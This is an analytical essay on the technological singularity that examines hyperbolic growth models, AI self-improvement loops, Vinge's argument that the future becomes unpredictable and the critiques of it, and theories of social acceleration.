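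Two recent studies use plots that make a hyperbola easier to recognise. Yakovenko plots 1/N against time, because a hyperbola then appears as a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. Before about 1700 growth followed a much slower curve, so he concludes that the hyperbola describes only three centuries, whereas von Foerster assumed it described the whole of history. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues plot the inverse of the growth rate, which is also a straight line for a hyperbola. They find that the 1960 formula describes the first 290 years of the industrial era very well and that the pattern has reversed over the last six decades.

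Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but this prediction is much less secure than his account of the past. His formula keeps 1/N from reaching zero by replacing the singularity with a peak on the same date, so the date of the peak follows from his choice of formula. The UN count for 2025 already equals his maximum, although he fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

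Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to Origo, better medicine, hygiene and food production had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive; as survival improved, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The 1960 paper had said that halting growth would require roughly this reduction. It described a deliberate control mechanism, called a "peoplo-stat", and suggested heavy taxes on large families as one possible measure.

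### From population to ideas and output

The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola in more detail in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people, so population and technology both grow faster as they increase. Ord reports that Kremer found the population's growth rate to be roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which is the equation above with r = 2. Kremer's combined equations produce hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

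This explanation also suggests why the curve ended. The loop depends on better technology leading to more people, but since the 1960s richer and healthier societies have mostly had smaller families. Ideas still improve technology without producing proportionally more people to have ideas. If machines could do research and people could build more of them as technology improved, the loop might close again. This possibility is the main reason economists and AI researchers still study equations that failed as population forecasts.

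In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman applied a similar equation to world economic output over about twelve thousand years, adding random shocks so that output could deviate from a smooth curve. His fit reached infinity around the middle of this century. Twenty years earlier, Johansen and Sornette had found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that population and output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They noted that population growth had peaked in 1970 and suggested that the transition to a new regime had already begun.

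Output, like population, has not kept to a hyperbola. On a hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising, but output grew faster in the 1960s than it has since. A singularity at mid-century would need a new cause of acceleration, such as automated research, and the strength of that cause cannot be estimated from data that predate it.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives

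t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total time is finite, A has a singularity at the end of it; otherwise, A never reaches infinity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = 0.01A² and a starting value of 1, the total is 100 years, as before.

Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. In the example with r = 2, the doublings take 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, which adds up to 100 years. But doubling times can also keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any number, although its terms shrink towards zero.

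If f(A) = kA log A, growth is double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A has to start above 1, because log 1 is zero. With k = 0.01 and a start at 2, A takes about 69 years to reach 4, then 41 years to reach 8 and 29 years to reach 16. After 100 years A is about 6.6, after 200 years about 168, after 300 years about 1.1 million and after 400 years about 27 million billion. Double exponential growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it has no singularity, because A is finite at every date.

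Such growth might arise if A is the number of AI systems doing research and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their findings. Total progress would then be proportional to A log A, where A is the number of researchers and log A is the benefit of sharing. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason. Kurzweil thought that technology had been growing at a double exponential rate, and he considered a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how to get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

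In the continuous equations, double exponential growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. Raising log A to any power above 1, even 1.01, restores the singularity. Ord would consider double exponential growth a minor case if self-improvement were really continuous.

### Why the length of each step matters

AI self-improvement happens in discrete steps, because a system has to exist before it can help build its successor, and building the successor takes time. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If every step takes a year, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains become.

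Suppose each step adds A² to A. In a continuous model, this would be hyperbolic growth. In discrete steps starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A is finite after every step.

A singularity is possible if the steps keep getting shorter. Ord proves that a loop of discrete steps has one if and only if two conditions hold:

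- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to infinity.

He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many stages. The condition on gains is weak. Adding 1 at every step satisfies it, and so does adding 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit.

Larger gains per step cannot produce a singularity if the steps shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the step times add up to infinity. In another example, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 units, and A becomes infinite at that moment. Ord concludes that singular growth depends mainly on how quickly the loop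 speeds up, and much less on how much each step achieves.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has the required speed-up. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers. When computing speed doubles, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, by which time speed would be infinite.

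Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and end 46.5 months after the start. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but takes a month and ends at 47.5 months. The seventh ends just after the four-year mark. At the date of the supposed singularity, six doublings have made computers 64 times as fast as at the beginning.

The floor changes the growth from singular to exponential, but it remains very fast. With one doubling a month, speed rises about 4,000-fold every year. By the end of the fifth year, computers have doubled in speed 18 times and are more than 260,000 times as fast as at the start. Even without the infinity, the model is still unrealistic because it leaves out limits on energy, materials and what a chip can do.

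Ord thinks some floor on how long a loop takes is very likely. The loops in AI development range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for finding a better way to train it, to decades for developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements. The longer ones include experiments, manufacturing and work done by people. If each turn of a loop with a floor improves ability by a fixed percentage, he expects exponential growth at the speed of human research, then acceleration as AI takes over the work, then a faster exponential once the floor is reached, and finally a plateau. Only the acceleration would look like the approach to a singularity.

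### How a fitted date can be an artefact

Fitting this kind of formula to any rising series will usually produce a singularity date, whether or not the series has one. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette, in their work on population, tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and let the exponent of the formula adjust. The best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later date with a larger exponent gives nearly the same curve over the years covered by the data. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues warn that fitting such a formula far from its singularity inevitably leads to large errors in its parameters, even when the curve matches the data well.

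*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking blog post, shows how the problem arises with AI data. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to five measures: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major model releases; the share of code written with the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The fitted curve reaches infinity on a Tuesday in 2034, and the post includes a countdown to that date in milliseconds.

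To find the date, Pedersen tried many dates and checked how well a hyperbola with its singularity at each one matched the data. A hyperbola bends sharply near its singularity but is almost straight far from it. If a series is roughly straight, the match keeps improving as the date moves further into the future, so the "best" date is just the last one tried. Only a series that bends towards a date has a best match within the range tried. Of the five series, only the number of papers had one, and when Pedersen left it out, the date moved to the edge of the search range.

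Because of this, errors in the other measures did not affect the date. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The date therefore reflects how quickly researchers took up a topic, as Pedersen says. Even that growth may level off when the topic goes out of fashion.

The post also draws the more serious conclusion that machines are improving at a constant rate while people react at an accelerating one. The data cannot support the claim about machines. The Copilot series has two points, and a hyperbola with two free parameters passes exactly through any two points. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already near the top, so the curve had to flatten regardless of how capable the models became. Pedersen took logarithms of the price data before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a straight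 line.

An index that combines many tests avoids some of these problems, because the harder tests can still measure progress after models have mastered the easy ones. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Its September 2026 update puts the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. These results contradict a constant rate over the whole period, but they show a single speed-up followed by a fairly steady climb rather than a hyperbola.

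Whether ability appears to grow linearly or exponentially depends on the units. Ord's example is the Elo rating of chess programs, which has risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning, so the programs have improved roughly linearly in rating and exponentially in strength. Both descriptions are correct. A singularity depends less on the units, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too.

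Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks per failure. If it improves until it never fails, the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, though its success rate has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, which disappears with a better choice of coordinates. He warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat similar. It measures the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, and it could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

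### Ceilings and diminishing returns

The physicist Theodore Modis has argued for decades that growth in a competitive environment follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data. When a quantity following the standard S-curve reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than that of the corresponding exponential. In Modis's view, Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.

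Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off. According to his "law of accelerating returns", a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, and the series of S-curves as a whole rises exponentially. He has said that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Kurzweil's law answers the objection for any one technology, but he assumes that a successor will always arrive in time.

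Fisher and Severini recount that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but it has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States. Internet use cannot exceed 100 per cent of a population, but nobody knows the corresponding maximum for technology as a whole. The S-curve therefore gives good reason to expect a limit but does not reliably show where it is.

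The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on growth before it reaches any ceiling. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. An economic study of several industries, cited by Fisher and Severini, supports the first point. It found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double over the same period just to keep progress steady.

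How much this counts against a singularity depends on whether the research effort can grow fast enough. Several recent models treat A as the efficiency of AI software and let AI do all the research. With a fixed amount of hardware, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. As Ord explains, the exponent in these models is

r = 1 + λ − β.

Here λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, while β is higher the faster new ideas get harder to find. The model produces a singularity if λ is greater than β, so diminishing returns do not rule one out if they are mild enough. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the model assumes that research needs only software labour.

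Jafari and colleagues add physical limits. Power supply, cooling and the speed at which chips move data restrict how quickly an AI system can improve, and a fixed cap on the yearly gain allows at most linear growth, whatever the value of r. People can raise the cap by building more power stations and data centres, but they cannot keep doing so in less and less time.

Ord accepts that there are limits, but argues that a model can be useful over a finite range. The example from the beginning of this section illustrates this if r = 2 and k = 0.01 are kept but the growth rate is multiplied by 1 − A/1,000, so that A can never exceed 1,000. The original curve reaches 100 at year 99, and the capped curve reaches it about six months later. At year 100, when the original curve is infinite, the capped curve is at about 185. Less than a year after that, it has passed 900 and is levelling off. So the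 original hyperbola is wrong about infinity, but it describes almost a century of growth very well and correctly predicts an abrupt change around year 100.

For most of that century, measurements could not have revealed the ceiling. Jafari and colleagues propose that companies track how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, which amounts to estimating r, and treat values above 1 as a warning. Ord considers such estimates useful but limited, because the condition for a singularity concerns the whole future of the curve, and growth can slow down or speed up later. Even a steadily increasing growth rate does not guarantee a singularity. A measure that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, would never become infinite.

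For this reason he suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year.

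## The claim that the future becomes impossible to predict

The prediction reading does not need any curve to reach infinity. It rests on an argument about minds, and its main source is the essay that Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA symposium in 1993. In the version that the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

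1. Technology will produce minds greater than human ones, and those minds will then drive events.
2. People cannot model minds greater than their own.
3. From then on, therefore, human forecasts fail.

Vinge argued for the first premise by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. He relied mainly on the same comparison for the second premise, arguing that a machine of the kind I. J. Good imagined would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

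The second premise is plausible only for some greater minds. Vinge called a mind "weakly" superhuman if it thinks like a person but much faster. People can form a fair idea of such a mind, as Vinge did when he imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and concluded that he would find a way out. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed until it had lived a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

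### The story nobody could write

Vinge had encountered this problem as a young writer. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay about his fiction, recounts that his first story was about a man made more intelligent by a computer. His sister persuaded him to write about a chimpanzee instead, and the magazine *Analog* published that story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966. When he later tried to sell the story about the man, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The essay is a second-hand source, so the exact wording of the note is uncertain.

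Science fiction writers have found ways around the difficulty. Vinge suggested a nuclear war in 1983, and in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke he also mentioned a universe where the limits on progress differ by region. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the main characters are in stasis during the decisive period and come out to find Earth's cities empty.

Campbell was probably right about fiction. A novelist who shows a superhuman mind at work has to invent its plans, and any plan a novelist can invent is within human ability. But a forecaster may only need to predict whether the plans will succeed, without having to invent them.

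### Whether greater minds would be a closed book

Many of the objections to Vinge's argument date from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

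Two contributions to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) address the premise that greater minds will drive events. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected a "resistive term", meaning that equipment fails, power runs out and the laws of physics still apply. The philosopher Max More pointed out that even very fast thinkers would have to wait for the results of experiments. Vinge replied to Benford that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure. Even so, physical limits would still constrain them, and anyone who knows those limits can predict something about the world after the Singularity. If nothing can travel faster than light, for example, no superhuman civilisation will reach the nearest star in under four years.

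Hanson's own comment attacked the second premise. Vinge had compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people, but Hanson denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale where none can understand those above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything in the abstract. People, in his view, can think abstractly and express a very wide range of ideas in language. They also have sciences of the mind and work in groups to manage systems that no individual could. In the open discussion, Damien Sullivan added that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. He said companies are already superhuman in what they can make, yet people still make forecasts in a world full of them.

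Hanson's argument is stronger on understanding than on prediction. People might understand a superhuman plan once somebody explained it to them, just as a student can follow a proof she would never have found, but they would have to predict the plan without that explanation. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but Hanson did not show that people could anticipate what greater minds would do.

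The programmer Hal Finney made a more modest case in the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), arguing that prediction does not require understanding. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice, ants and cockroaches thrive in human company. Their instincts amount to a crude model of human behaviour that works for the few things an insect needs to know. People might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour while understanding almost nothing of posthuman thought. The comparison also suggests how limited such predictions would be, since a cockroach that has learned to avoid feet cannot foresee insecticide.

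### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Even if people could not model greater minds, it would not follow that all their forecasts fail. Chess is the usual counterexample, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is among those who have used it. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, E is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With a lead of 800 points it is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A weak player watching the game cannot name the stronger side's moves, since anyone who could reliably do so would play equally well. The same observer can still predict the score, and the prediction becomes more certain as the gap in ability grows. This is the reverse of what Vinge's argument would lead one to expect.

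The forecast works because the observer knows that both players want to win, the rules define winning, and the rating summarises many earlier games played under those rules. The opponents must also be unequal. When two very strong players have the same rating, the formula gives each an expected score of 50 per cent, so knowing how strong they are does not help the observer predict which will win.

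Some questions about a world with superhuman minds would meet these conditions. If such minds wanted to cure a particular disease, it might be reasonable to bet on a cure without knowing the method. Vinge came close to saying this in his replies to the symposium, where he recalled suggesting that any goal might be attainable after the singularity if people can state it and objectively measure success. He also accepted that another commentator, Michael Nielsen, had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

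Unlike a game, a society has no agreed score, and its many parties want different things. Minds greater than ours might be evenly matched against one another. They might also change the rules, and we have no earlier games from which to rate them.

In his comment *Singularity and Predictability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated extremely fast progress, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability, three ideas that Vinge had combined. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because the other two could come true without it. Taken literally, unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects on what came after. The definition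 in Thorstad's 2024 critique leaves unpredictability out. It requires accelerated growth in some quantity that results in a discontinuity in human history.

Bostrom then proposed a way to find the missing goal. Superintelligent machines would have the values their makers gave them, and technology powerful enough to reshape the world to match. Each plausible set of values would therefore lead to an end state, which he called an attractor, and history would move towards one of these. To predict which one, a forecaster would have to work out what the most influential people will value when they build the first superintelligence. Whatever the details, he also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

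Bostrom admitted that this knowledge might be limited. Someone could know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would achieve it, or to imagine what living there would be like. The larger difficulty is his assumption that the machine would have the values its makers intended. In 1998 he allowed that a serious mistake might give it other values, but he set that case aside. By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he treated it as a central danger. If the makers can fail, knowing their values is not enough to predict the end state. His forecast about expansion into space is more robust, because more matter and energy would help with many different goals.

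### Calling the future unknowable and then describing it

Hanson also accused Vinge of inconsistency. Vinge had called the world after the singularity "completely unknowable", yet he admitted that he liked to think about what it would be like. Hanson worried more about Vinge's readers than about Vinge, because some of them regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse that world. He asked Vinge to rebuke those readers.

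The 1993 essay gives good grounds for the charge. In it, Vinge argued that nobody could confine superhuman minds, considered human extinction possible, and wrote that the "best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. If that world were completely unknowable, no guess about it could be better than any other.

In his reply Vinge made a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still favoured the stronger version intuitively, but increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible. On that view, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He had meant the comparison with general relativity to suggest a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated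 description becomes necessary. Hanson wrote during the discussion that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable". Five years later, however, Vinge told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

Vinge defended his speculations as scenarios, which he said naturally contradict one another but help in deciding what signs to watch for. He thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. This approach is reasonable, but scenarios can guide a decision only if some are more likely than others. In September 1998, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and a future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software, as the second most likely.

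Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* offers a better defence. It argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond anything now conceivable without being able to say what those ideas will be. Being unsure what a change will involve is consistent with being confident that it will be profound, and the chess observer is in the same position.

But this defence creates a problem for people who expect profound change. If they could know nothing at all about the later world, they could not rule out that life there would go on much as before. Expecting profound change is already a forecast, so it contradicts the claim that forecasting is impossible. They can still claim that the future is predictable only to a limited degree. Hanson made this point in *Re: The Singularity*, a post from July 1998, when he wrote of the "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up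 toy and something incomprehensible.

### Popper's argument applies to every age

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general argument against forecasting history that does not involve greater minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The crucial second premise rests on logic, because someone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the wheel. To predict its invention, a person in the Stone Age would have to explain what a wheel is, and would thereby have invented it.

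Popper meant the argument to cover calculating machines and whole societies as well as individuals. It implies that superhuman minds could not foresee their own discoveries either. If he is right, this limit on forecasting existed before the printing press and will exist after any singularity, so it does not distinguish the singularity from any other time.

Popper's argument also leaves room for some prediction. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out only forecasts of developments that depend on new knowledge. Even some of those forecasts seem possible. For decades the semiconductor industry correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, although nobody could describe in advance the inventions that would make it happen. Popper's argument also doesn't rule out that a faster or better-informed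 mind could predict a slower one, and Vinge adds that people would be the slower minds.

If unpredictability defines the singularity, its date also depends on who is forecasting. In *Re: Black Goo*, an earlier mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that by this definition no singularity would occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction, however fast machines improved. Alexander Chislenko preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and thought that most people had already reached that point. In the 1998 discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that people who became more intelligent along the way would never reach it, because they would also see further ahead.

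Vinge agreed that such people would regard the singularity more as a horizon. He kept the term "singularity" because he expected a change comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for the mind's ordinary flexibility to handle. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, where calling the child an enhanced embryo would hardly describe what has happened.

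### Measuring how far ahead forecasts reach

A defender of the prediction reading can accept Popper's argument and reply that, although forecasts can only ever reach a limited distance ahead, that distance can still shrink. If new knowledge makes forecasts fail, faster growth of knowledge should make them fail sooner.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that forecasts stay useful until some measure of technology has doubled. If technology grows exponentially and doubles every 20 years, the range of useful forecasts is always 20 years. On the hyperbola 100/(100 − t) from the previous section, the range falls from 50 years at the start to 5 years at year 90 and six months at year 99. In this model, the range shrinks over time only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising, which does not happen in exponential growth, however fast. One doubling is only an illustration, but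 any fixed number of doublings gives the same pattern.

Vinge believed he had noticed something like this in his own work. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the text he presented at the NASA symposium, he recalled that in the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed to be about eighteen months. He conceded that he might be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same effect in other writers.

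Researchers could test the claim by scoring dated forecasts that give probabilities on questions with clear answers. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Researchers can then compare the forecasters' average score B with the average B₀ of a simple rule, such as assuming that events will be as frequent as in the past. The forecasters' skill is 1 − B/B₀, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do only as well as the rule.

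Skill usually falls as the lead time of a forecast grows. The range of prediction could be defined as the longest lead time at which skill stays above some threshold, say 0.1. If forecasts made in one decade stayed above the threshold up to ten years ahead, and forecasts on the same kinds of question made two decades later did so only up to three years ahead, the range would have shrunk. Meteorologists have tracked their forecasts in a broadly similar way for decades, and the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade. Growing knowledge does not always shorten the range, because forecasters learn too.

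Forecasts of history would be harder to score than forecasts of the weather. Somebody has to think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer, so the method misses the surprises that matter most to Vinge's argument. A partial remedy would be to list the most important developments of each year and check how long beforehand anyone had published a forecast about them. The range of forecasts would also vary widely by subject, from centuries for eclipses to decades for population and perhaps months for new software, so the future as a whole need not become unpredictable at a single date. Because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, the longer forecasts would reveal a rapid shrinking of the range only after it had happened.

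## How faster change can make a practice stop working

The practice reading is only that change can become too fast for people's ways of doing things to survive. Ulam's 1958 sentence doesn't explain how this could happen, but his friend von Neumann had published part of an explanation in 1955.

### Speed that went into size

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for the business magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann wrote that cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication had each made the other two more effective. He thought industrial societies had used the resulting speed mainly to extend the area that each process covered. Human reaction times, habits and other facts about bodies and minds set most time scales, so people did bigger things in the same time, and companies, states and economies grew accordingly.

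Travel is a simple example. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, puts top speeds at roughly 15 kilometres an hour before industrialisation and well over 1,000 today. A traveller willing to spend ten hours could once get 150 kilometres from home and can now get 10,000, so she can reach far more of the world, but her journey takes just as long. No two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so at 2,000 kilometres an hour she could reach any of them in that time, and any further increase in speed could only shorten the trip.

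Von Neumann believed that the world had reached this limit or come close to it. His clearest evidence was military. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was large enough. After 1945, he thought, aircraft and communications might have made every country too small even without nuclear weapons. Once activity could no longer spread over a larger area, further acceleration would have to shorten the time people had to respond. He feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could now decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure, a danger that does not require change to become infinitely fast.

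Several of his predictions were wrong, including that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate by then. The argument about area does not depend on those predictions, but it assumes that only a larger area can absorb extra speed. The size of the Earth limits the area, but people can still absorb some of the extra speed by doing more within it. Rosa reports that car owners have used their faster transport for more frequent or longer trips, so their total travel time has hardly changed.

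### What a practice depends on

A practice is a shared, learned way of doing something, such as voting, sitting an exam or writing a scientific paper. *Social Practices Under the Acceleration Regime* (Gros and López-González, 2026) draws on several accounts of practices. The sociologist Andreas Reckwitz describes them as bodily routines that rest on shared, mostly unspoken knowledge. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi adds that a practice has a built-in aim, and that its rules separate good performances from bad ones because they serve that aim. For example, medicine requires a full examination because a doctor who skips half of it may miss the disease.

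These accounts suggest that a practice depends on people who have learned it, expectations that hold long enough to act on, and feedback that arrives in time to correct mistakes. Voting depends on all three. Voters have to learn how parties behave and what a government can do. They need to be confident that a promise made in the spring will still concern a real problem in the autumn. They also have to see some results before the next election to tell whether they chose badly.

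Acceleration can also damage a practice whose rules are still valid, by leaving too little time to follow them. Gros and López-González give scientific research as an example. They argue that the pressure to publish quickly undermines the conditions for developing theories, collecting data and interpreting them well, all of which take time. Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods helps to explain the pressure. Understanding is a good internal to research, while money and prestige are external to it, and a university that rewards the number of papers puts the external goods first. This is plausible, but Gros and López-González are introducing a journal issue and offer no measurements of how much research has suffered.

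Hurried work and outdated rules call for different remedies. A researcher with too many deadlines needs fewer of them, but that will not be enough if her methods go out of date before she has mastered them.

### When experience stops being a guide

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck studied how far people can rely on the past when they think about the future. The last essay in his *Futures Past*, a collection published in German in 1979, contrasts the "space of experience" with the "horizon of expectation". Experience includes what people remember and what earlier generations have passed on to them, while expectation includes what they hope for, fear and plan. For most European peasants before the eighteenth century, what they expected was close to what they had experienced. Work followed the seasons, and what a farmer had learned from his parents was a good guide to what his children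 would need to know. Christians expected the world to end, but this did not change how they needed to farm.

Koselleck argued that experience and expectation moved apart in the modern period, as people began to expect a future unlike anything in the past. He was especially interested in what he called the *Sattelzeit* ("saddle period"). The *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, which opens a collection of his essays, dates it from the Enlightenment of the mid-eighteenth century to the revolutions of 1848 and 1849.

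A gap of this kind need not stop a practice from working. Someone who expects wages to rise every year can still plan, even though she expects the future to differ from the past. A practice can stop working when expectations do not last. In *Im Zug der Zeit*, whose subtitle means "shortened stay in the present", the philosopher Hermann Lübbe used "the present" to mean the period during which conditions stay stable enough for people to use what they have learned. The more a society innovates, the sooner its knowledge goes out of date, and Lübbe called the result a contraction of the present.

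Rosa builds on both of them. He defines the past as what no longer holds, the future as what does not yet hold, and the present as the time between them. The length of the present can differ from one activity to another. A carpenter's knowledge of oak may hold for a lifetime, while her knowledge of the software that runs her saw may hold for three years. This makes the idea useful for studying practices, because each can be examined separately.

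Torres (2026), in *Theorizing Social Acceleration*, instead takes Lübbe's phrase to describe a society that cannot imagine history beyond its most urgent problems, so that politicians deal only with immediate issues. A short present in Rosa's sense might well produce this kind of politics. But a government can also be short-sighted in a stable world, for instance because an election is near, so short-sightedness alone is poor evidence that conditions are changing faster.

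### Rosa's three accelerations

Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time and distinguishes three kinds. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change is the contraction of the present that Lübbe described. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more actions or experiences into a day by acting faster, taking fewer breaks or doing several things at once.

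Each kind of acceleration can occur without the others. If a political party rewrites its programme every two years instead of every four, social change has sped up without any new machine. Computer processors can become much faster without changing how anyone works or lives. Technical acceleration should slow the pace of life, because people who travel the same distance at twice the speed save half their travelling time. If they triple the distance, though, the journey takes one and a half times as long. Time becomes scarce when the amount of activity grows faster than the speed at which people can do it.

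Von Neumann had seen a similar pattern in states and economies, and Rosa finds it in the home. In a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people, those with a washing machine spent four more minutes a day on housework than those without one. Rosa takes this as a sign that households use the time they save to do more washing. The comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests, since families with a lot of laundry have more reason to buy a washing machine.

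Desynchronisation is Rosa's term for the strain that arises when one part of society speeds up and another part that has to coordinate with it cannot follow. Suppose companies replace a product every year and a court needs three years to decide whether the product is safe. The court may work as well as it always has, but by the time it rules, the product is no longer on sale. Gros and López-González see a serious mismatch of this kind between technology and political deliberation, which is often slow.

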